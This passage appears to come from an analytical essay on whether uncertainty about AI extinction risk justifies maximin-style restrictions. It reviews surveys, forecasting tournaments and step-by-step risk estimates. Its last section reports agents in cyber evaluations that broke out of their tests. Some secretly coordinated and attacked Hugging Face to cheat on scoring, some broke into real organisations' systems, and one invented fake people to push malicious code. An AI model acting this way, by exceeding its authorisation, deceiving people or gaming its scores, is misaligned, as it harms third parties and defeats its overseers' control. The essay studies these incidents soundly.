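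Neither conclusion follows from the uncertainty. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, points out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI are likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about probability. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. Englander also asks why, if policies must be helpful when the risk is negligible, they need not also be helpful when it is high.

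Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Criminal courts place the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, so Price thinks the people who want to dismiss it should have to meet the higher standard of evidence. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to guard against unjustified interference with people's freedom or complacency about a disaster, and better forecasts would not resolve that disagreement.

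Price's principle is a reason to take a danger seriously, which may mean studying it or preparing for it. It doesn't follow that we should stop AI development, since a ban also has drawbacks.

### Can Tokson have it both ways?

Tokson also argues that the risk is more quantifiable than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. He divides an AI extinction into parts: researchers develop AI that exceeds human abilities, its goals conflict with human interests, and it displaces humanity as a more capable species displaces a weaker one. Each part has precedents. AI systems already outperform people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, found that the quickest way was to delete it all, and corporations and human agents often fail the people they are supposed to serve. Humans and invasive animals have driven many other species to extinction. Tokson says that we can estimate the probability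 of the whole simply by multiplying the probabilities of the parts.

The chance of extinction is simple to calculate once we have a probability for each step. If the chance of superhuman AI is 50%, the chance that it conflicts with human interests if it is built is 40%, and the chance that it causes extinction if there is a conflict is 50%, then the chance of extinction by this route is 10%. But suppose we are sure only that the first figure lies between 20% and 90%, the second between 5% and 60%, and the third between 5% and 50%. The result could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 27%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when uncertainty of this kind spans several orders of magnitude.

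These invented numbers show why Tokson's two arguments don't fit together well. If the precedents are close enough to give a usable estimate, Rawls's probability condition fails, and a government should compare the expected costs and benefits. If they are not, the condition may hold, but the multiplication has not shown how large the risk is. Tokson himself accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the likely loss of innovation outweighs AI's harms, but maximin does not allow that kind of cost-benefit comparison.

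He could reply that the precedents establish only a minimum for the risk. They may be enough to rule out a risk as low as one in a billion, but not to determine whether it is 1% or 20%. This position is consistent and quite plausible. The uncertainty is then bounded, so he would have to show that the bounds don't settle which option to choose before he could appeal to maximin.

Other writers begin from the same uncertainty but propose measures between a ban and inaction. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that regulators can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and should arrange for redress and insurance after they occur. That may work for faulty medical advice or a lost job, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan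 and Kapoor recommend making it a policy goal in its own right to reduce uncertainty, and building resilience against catastrophes. Someone who accepted maximin could support both recommendations, though neither rules out the worst case.

### Is not knowing a reason for calm?

The economist Tyler Cowen treats uncertainty about AI as a reason to go ahead with it. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He argues that nobody foresaw at the start that the printing press would bring the Wars of Religion and the scientific revolution, and that it was still worth having. Cowen also thinks that arguing about the distant future makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society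 will hold together. He calls extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it was going to do, and that wouldn't be reassuring.

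Alexander considers two other arguments Cowen might be making. One is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity's survival, so we should assume that this one won't. Alexander offers a different comparison, saying that about a dozen human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, which wiped out its predecessor each time. The first comparison suggests a risk near zero and the second a risk near 100%, so someone has to argue for choosing one over the other. Cowen's other possible argument is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. But by that reasoning, one could make the risk from the starship as small as one liked by inventing more stories about friendly aliens. The stories aren't equally likely, and some are much more specific than others.

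These replies are convincing, but Alexander adds a rule of his own that is open to the same objection. If we are totally uncertain whether a statement is true, he says, we should give it a probability of 50%. For "AI will cause extinction", that means dividing the future into two possibilities and treating them as equal. If we divide it into extinction, stagnation and prosperity, the same procedure gives one third. Ignorance doesn't tell us how to divide the future, so it can't tell us that the probability is 50%. (Alexander's own estimate is 33%, but he says he reached it after thinking about the question a lot.)

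Cowen's agnosticism also goes further than his examples justify. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* notes that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down without foreseeing everything nuclear power will do to society. Someone could likewise have good evidence that a particular way of building AI is dangerous, even if they can't predict the next century.

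Cowen's better argument, which Alexander mostly doesn't address, is that there is no safe and stable option to choose, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. If development stopped in the United States, China might build the technology instead, and humanity would still face its other dangers without AI's help. Stopping may therefore also end badly, which lowers the assured minimum for maximin, though it doesn't make AI any less likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument also requires Cowen to make predictions about the world without AI, which a radical agnostic isn't well placed to do.

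### What a stated probability can hide

The probability condition may be met even though many experts state a probability of AI catastrophe. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains why. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might say the probability of rolling a star is one third, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is one sixth. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, is four sixths. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

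Lohn defines a probability as the evidence for an outcome divided by the total evidence for and against it, so the calculation leaves out how much is unknown. Two people could both put the risk of catastrophe at 25% on very different evidence. One might have evidence of 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against, with nothing unknown. The other might have 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with the remaining 0.996 unknown. A government could use the first person's estimate, but Rawls would surely call the second person's extremely insecure.

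Disagreement can be equally hard to interpret. In one study, a group worried about AI gave extinction a probability 250 times higher than a group of sceptics did. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same evidence for catastrophe, if the sceptics had much more evidence against it and the worried group was more ignorant. He presents this only as a mathematical possibility. The groups gave different reasons, which suggests that they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe.

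Combining experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%, because each expert adds some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If the remainders are instead evidence that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is only about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. A government that knew only the 15% and 20% figures couldn't tell which result was right.

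Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that the formulas for combining them sometimes give strange results. He knows of nobody who has used them to study AI risk. Experts' probabilities alone can't settle whether Rawls's condition holds. Surveys would also have to ask experts how much they think they don't know.

### When a range is enough

Even if no single probability is justified, a range might be, and a range is enough to choose between two options if the probability at which they are equally good lies outside it. Regulators already reason this way. Sunstein gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, although nobody knows how likely any figure in the range is.

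Suppose the risk of catastrophe from building advanced AI is between 1% and 20%, pausing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. The break-even risk then depends on what we gain if building goes well. The table shows the expected value of building at 1% and 20% risk for three possible gains.

| Gain if building goes well | Break-even risk | Value of building at 1% risk | Value of building at 20% risk | Better option |
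| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5% | −5 | −196 | Pause |
| 111 | 10% | 100 | −111 | Depends on the risk |
| 1,000 | 50% | 980 | 600 | Build |

Maximin favours pausing in every row, even the last, where building has the higher expected value at every probability we think possible. Not knowing where in the range the true risk lies matters only when the break-even risk is 10%.

In that case research on the risk is especially valuable, because learning that the true figure was below 5% would settle the question in favour of building. A government that had to decide now might reasonably be cautious and use the 20% figure. This is the ambiguity aversion that Buchak describes, and it favours pausing. But it isn't maximin, because a government that reasoned this way would build if the top of the range fell to 5%, while maximin would still rule out building.

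The range has to measure how much the decision changes the risk. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that people who estimate AI risk rarely make clear what they assume will be done about it in the meantime. If building now carries a 10% risk and building after a pause carries 6%, the pause removes only four percentage points of risk, and that reduction has to outweigh the pause's disadvantages. The table assumes that pausing removes all of the risk.

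A more basic objection is that the ends of a range need as much justification as a single number. Phillips-Robins makes a similar objection to the requirement that a threat be plausible. Someone has to decide how probable a threat must be to count, and he thinks that if we use numbers for that, we might as well use them for a full comparison of costs and benefits. But it is often easier to know that a quantity exceeds some limit than to know what it is. I can be sure that a stranger is over four feet tall without knowing his height.

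If the limit on acceptable risk is low enough, we need to know very little about the probability of catastrophe to apply it. Price suggests, as "a very crude upper bound", that we should accept no more risk from species-threatening AI than we accept of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in 10 million. If that were the break-even risk, hardly any serious estimate would fall below it, and we could decide to stop without maximin. But airlines can achieve that accident rate and still fly. Using the same figure as the break-even risk for AI assumes that the benefits of advanced AI are only about a ten-millionth as large as the harm from a catastrophe.

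Under the range test, two of Rawls's conditions are also hard to meet together. When the gains are small, the break-even risk is usually low, so a range like 1% to 20% lies entirely above it and maximin is unnecessary. When the gains are large enough to bring the break-even risk into the range, it is harder to claim that we care very little about them. Both conditions can still hold if the range extends far enough down. With a break-even risk of 0.5% and a range from 0.01% to 20%, the gains are small and the probabilities do not settle the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI, but one of their arguments may help the defender of maximin. If they are right that forecasters could overstate a tiny risk many times over without anyone noticing, the low end of that range is difficult to rule out.

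## What surveys, forecasting tournaments and step-by-step estimates show

Whether a range of probabilities can settle the choice depends on its endpoints. Many of the published figures for AI come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents had published at six leading AI venues and made up about 15% of those AI Impacts contacted.

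Every respondent was asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The median was also 5% when AI Impacts asked the same question in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that used the same five outcomes and found a median of 2% for the worst one.

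Each respondent in 2023 also answered one of three more direct questions, which AI Impacts assigned at random.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
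| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet the group that read the narrower question gave the higher median. The groups were random, so they probably didn't hold different views. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

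The five-outcome question, by contrast, produced an oddly low estimate. "Extremely bad" covers extinction and anything comparably bad, so it should receive at least as much probability as extinction or disempowerment. But its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question in the first row. The same researchers therefore appear to put the risk at 9% or 16% depending on the format of the question. Perhaps people assign less probability to a disaster when they have to leave room for four other outcomes.

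Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

### The 2024 round, and who answers

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median could double if just a few people in a hundred changed their answer from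 5% to 10%, because people tend to answer in round numbers and 47% had already given 10% or more in 2023.

Across the three wordings in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from.

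A median also doesn't show how far apart the individual answers are. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because the models have probably learned from what people have written about the risk, including earlier surveys. About a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters.

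Some sceptics refuse to answer the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of people who already fear existential risk. If many researchers reacted as he did, the survey's median risk estimate is too high.

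AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence against the charge that worried people inflated the result. But it also suggests that the 5% reflects little careful study, since people who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same number. AI Impacts recommends treating the figures as rough estimates. It thinks they are still useful because they refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway.

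The selection problem is much worse when respondents choose themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a nearly identical question before the event began, with a median answer in the 40–60% band. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and another, Neel Nanda, at no less than 10%. The filmmakers say their sample is not representative. We can't infer from these figures what experts in general believe.

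### Easier questions than extinction

Some surveys cover smaller disasters. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so although these results are a reason for safety measures, they provide very little evidence about whether AI could produce an outcome as bad as the outcomes condition requires.

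In other surveys, researchers judged whether a disaster is plausible instead of estimating its probability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether an AI system that can improve itself could plausibly pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30% said it was very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. The sample is small, and a "major risk" could mean many things. Still, such answers are relevant to Gardiner's requirement that the worst case be realistic, and researchers can give them without knowing the probability.

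A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security professionals to compare the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI with the risk they would accept in order to keep pursuing world leadership in the technology. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that, for most of them, the risk already matched or exceeded that level. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the survey. The risk a person would accept is roughly their break-even risk, so this question is closer to the actual decision because it takes into account the gains that most surveys leave out.

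AI researchers are more divided about what to do. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance to extremely good outcomes and 5% to extremely bad ones, and 64% gave some chance to both. Many of these researchers see both a serious risk and a great deal to gain, which makes it hard to cite them in support of maximin.

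### Experts against superforecasters

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. Over several months in 2022, participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts alone, then joined teams and tried to persuade one another (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023).

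The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and a small group of specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. After months of debate, the groups' forecasts were little closer.

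The gap between 0.38% and 3% is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals that Grace and colleagues give for the two medians overlap slightly. The interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. These intervals estimate how much each median might have changed if the Institute had recruited different people of the same kind. They are not ranges for the risk itself, and with a large enough sample they would be very narrow even if everyone was guessing.

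The Institute then tried a more intensive format in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024), which brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, talked for weeks, and tried to identify the questions behind their disagreement. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which still left the concerned group's figure about 170 times higher.

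The two groups had plenty of time to understand each other's positions, so confusion about them can't explain much of the disagreement. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So the sceptics thought AI could do serious harm, but mostly doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century.

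### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for a crux, a question whose answer would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

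An invented example shows why the expected reduction is so small. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and thinks a bad test result is as likely as a good one. If she would move to 25% after a bad result, she should move to 15% after a good one, because her present estimate must be the average of the two. A sceptic at 0.12% might double his estimate after a bad result and still be at only 0.24%. A bad result would then widen the gap between them, and a good one would leave most of it.

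This matters for option value because the case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If the participants were right about what would change their minds, several years of this kind of evidence would leave the two sides almost as far apart as before, and a pause meant to last until experts agreed might never end. But the participants may have been wrong, since people are not always good at predicting what would persuade them, and an event more dramatic than a test result might move them further.

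### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters divide the catastrophe into steps, as Tokson does, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimates the probability that by 2070 people will lose control to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with slightly wrong goals might have reason to acquire it and resist correction.

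Carlsmith gives a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The table shows his figures and what happens if every figure is 20 percentage points lower or higher (with a ceiling of 99%).

| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 45% | 85% |
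| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 60% | 99% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 45% | 85% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 99% |
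| All six | 5% | 0.4% | 25% |

Carlsmith's own figures multiply to 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. With the lower figures the risk is 0.4%, and with the higher ones it is 25%, about seventy times as much. Moving each figure by 30 points instead of 20 gives 0.04% and 43%, a roughly thousandfold difference. Few people could say with confidence that the third step's probability is 40% rather than 20%.

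The errors in these calculations tend to run in the same direction. Someone who trusts engineers to make AI safe will probably also trust governments to contain it if the engineers fail, so his figures are likely to be too low at every step. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but general optimism or pessimism affects all six figures and compounds when they are multiplied. Breaking the estimate into steps is most useful for showing where two people disagree.

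The number of steps can also affect the estimate. People are often reluctant to give any step more than 90%, and six steps at 80% each reduce the total to 26%. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in his review of Carlsmith's report that dividing the problem this way makes disaster look like a series of coincidences. He thinks disaster will happen unless several things go right. One could equally list the steps needed for safety, multiply their probabilities, and get a small probability of survival. Carlsmith's estimate also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the risk from deliberate misuse of AI would have to be added to it.

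Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to give their own probabilities. David Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks many estimates of existential risk are exaggerated, gave 0.00002%. Soares gave more than 77%, almost four million times as much. Several others gave single-digit percentages. They had all read the same long report and used much the same steps, so following a shared structure doesn't ensure that people reach similar estimates.

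### Have these people earned trust as forecasters?

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compares 2022 forecasts on the tournament's short-term questions with what had happened by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

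The experts did better on these questions, but across all the tournament's subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. The Institute also found no sign that participants who were more accurate in the short term gave systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. If accurate forecasters had clustered near 0.1% or near 20%, that would have been a weak reason to trust that figure.

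Experts still seem to expect too little progress. Since 2025, the Institute has repeatedly surveyed a larger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, but more than the public does. For example, experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

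Changes in the AI Impacts survey results support the same conclusion. The year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something, but a thirteen-year shift in little more than a year suggests that the earlier estimate had little evidence behind it.

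People who underestimated progress on benchmarks did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction. Benchmarks are mainly evidence about Carlsmith's first step, whether capable enough systems can be built at all. Raising that step from 65% to certainty and leaving the others alone increases his total from about 5% to about 8%. Most of the disagreement concerns the later steps, such as whether such systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, which a mathematics competition doesn't test. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still put the risk at 0.12%.

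Faster progress could affect the later steps too, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. Someone who thinks safety depends mostly on having enough time should raise their estimate of the risk when progress is faster than they expected, but someone who thinks more capable systems are also easier to direct might lower theirs. Both groups of forecasters have been poor at predicting the speed of AI progress, and their track record is little help in choosing between their figures for extinction.

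### What kind of disagreement is it?

The surveys give a range of opinions, perhaps from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. The true risk, or the best-supported estimate of it, may lie outside that range, whose ends depend on whom the organisers invited. Carlsmith's reviewers would give a range of 0.00002% to 77%, which is so wide that it would settle hardly any choices.

The figures still provide some information. They show that concern about extinction is common among people who build AI, and that most superforecasters, who had no professional reason to worry about AI, put the risk above zero. That is enough to make the danger plausible in Gardiner's sense. The answers are also more consistent than pure guesses would be, since people whose estimates of extinction risk differ a hundredfold can agree about when AI will surpass humans and how much harm it may do in the very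 long run.

The disagreement looks most like a dispute between two models of the world. In the first, a species that builds something more capable than itself will probably lose control of it unless it solves a difficult problem in time. In the second, societies adapt to new technologies, correct their mistakes, and are extremely hard to wipe out. An estimate of 20% seems reasonable under the first model and strange under the second, and the reverse is true of 0.12%. There is no special reason to trust an average of the two figures. Their ordinary average is about 10% and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%, but hardly anyone in either group holds either view.

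A government can still work out how confident in the worried model it would have to be to change its decision. Suppose it gives that model a probability *w* of being right, and puts the risk at 20% if the model is right and 0.12% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.12% + 19.88% × *w*. If a pause would remove the risk, a *w* of only about 2% is enough to make pausing better when the gains from advanced AI are small and the break-even risk is 0.5%. When the gains are large enough to raise the break-even risk to 10%, *w* has to be about 50%. If the break-even risk is 83%, building is better even if the government is certain that the worried model is right.

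The forecasts therefore only partly support the probability condition. The support is strongest when the break-even risk is a few per cent or more. In that range, the decision depends on how far one trusts each model, and neither track records nor discussion has shown how much trust each deserves.

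## What the observed behaviour of AI systems adds

Forecasters disagree most about whether very capable AI systems would act against people's wishes, and whether people could stop them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence on these questions. Each had been testing how well AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, could carry out cyberattacks. All three found that some agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations outside the test.

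The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI gave its agents tasks that involved attacking software in a closed environment. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group.

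OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI discovered shortly afterwards that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

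### What the counts measure

These reports give a count of events over a known number of trials, which the surveys could not provide. But the trials differ a great deal.

| What happened | Count | Out of | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK test: runs with unsanctioned action, all seven models | 10 | 122 runs | 8% |
| UK test: the same, Anthropic's Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| UK test: the same, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 runs | 3% |
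| Anthropic's review: runs that broke into a real organisation's systems | 6 | 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| Hugging Face: agents that joined the attack | about 700 | about 1,200 that used the message board | 58% |

AISI also counted 19 separate unsanctioned actions in its ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent was responsible for most of the actions, so dividing 19 by 122 would give a misleading rate of misbehaviour. The ten runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused accounts it had set up. The usual margin-of-error formulas assume independent trials, so they would make the 21% look more precise than it is.

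Anthropic's rate is about one in 23,500, thousands of times lower than Mythos 5's rate in the UK test, but this doesn't show that Claude models are usually thousands of times safer. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test. The incidents could occur only in the less common runs where Claude had an open connection and a reason to think that a real system was part of the exercise. The rate among those runs could be far higher, but Anthropic does not report how many there were.

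In the Hugging Face case, the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents we count. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and withheld the exact number. If there were 35,000, about 2% joined. Among agents that used the message board, 58% joined, and METR found that over 90% did among the 533 that had been on the board for some time when the attack began. The 2% is relevant to how often agents start behaving this way, and the 90% to what they do once others have started. None of these figures is the probability that an AI agent will attack someone in ordinary use, and AISI says of its own test that it "cannot yet say how likely" such behaviour is elsewhere.

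### From an incident to a catastrophe

The incidents show that AI agents can pursue a goal by means that nobody authorised, deceive people and work together, even when nobody tells them to. Observing this part of a catastrophe scenario provides stronger evidence than an analogy with invasive species, and it helps to meet Gardiner's requirement that the worst case be realistic. But extinction also requires AI systems to gain far more power than these agents had, and to keep it when people try to take it back.

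The incidents leave much of Carlsmith's six-step estimate open. Suppose they persuade someone that it is much harder to build AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, and she raises the probability of his third step from 40% to 80%. His total doubles from about 5% to about 10%. But a sceptic who makes the same change and puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 1%, instead of Carlsmith's 40%, gets a total of about 0.26%. The incidents provide little evidence for either estimate of that chance.

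The agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired access as a means to another goal, as Carlsmith's argument would lead one to expect, but that goal was a passing score. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This is only partly reassuring, since an agent with an ordinary goal can do great harm if it will use any means to achieve it.

How much the incidents should change a government's estimate of the risk depends on how surprising they were. Suppose the government thinks the worried and sceptical models of the world are equally likely to be right, which puts the risk at about 10%. If incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now under the worried model and a 60% chance under the sceptical model, the government should become 60% confident in the worried model and raise its estimate to about 12%. If they had only a 10% chance under the sceptical model,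 the government should become 90% confident in the worried model and raise its estimate to about 18%. The first case seems closer to the truth, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study already expected AI to do serious harm short of extinction.

A long record without a catastrophe puts only a weak upper limit on the risk. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. None of the 141,006 runs ended in catastrophe, so the upper limit is about one in 47,000 per run. At that rate, a developer that carried out a million runs would expect about 21 catastrophes. The limit also applies only to similar runs by similar systems.

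### A harm that researchers can test

A narrower danger is that AI might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested one part of this danger with a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

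The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI between 1.6% and 17%. The trial found no statistically significant effect, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could not rule out a large one.

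Other results favoured the group with AI, whose members reached more of the intermediate stages and did somewhat better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, though the data are also compatible with no benefit.

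The researchers turned uncertainty into measurable risk by defining success beforehand, assigning people at random and comparing them with a control group. Unlike a larger survey of forecasters, a larger trial would give a more accurate estimate of AI's effect on novices. A government worried about this effect doesn't need maximin as long as it can afford another trial.

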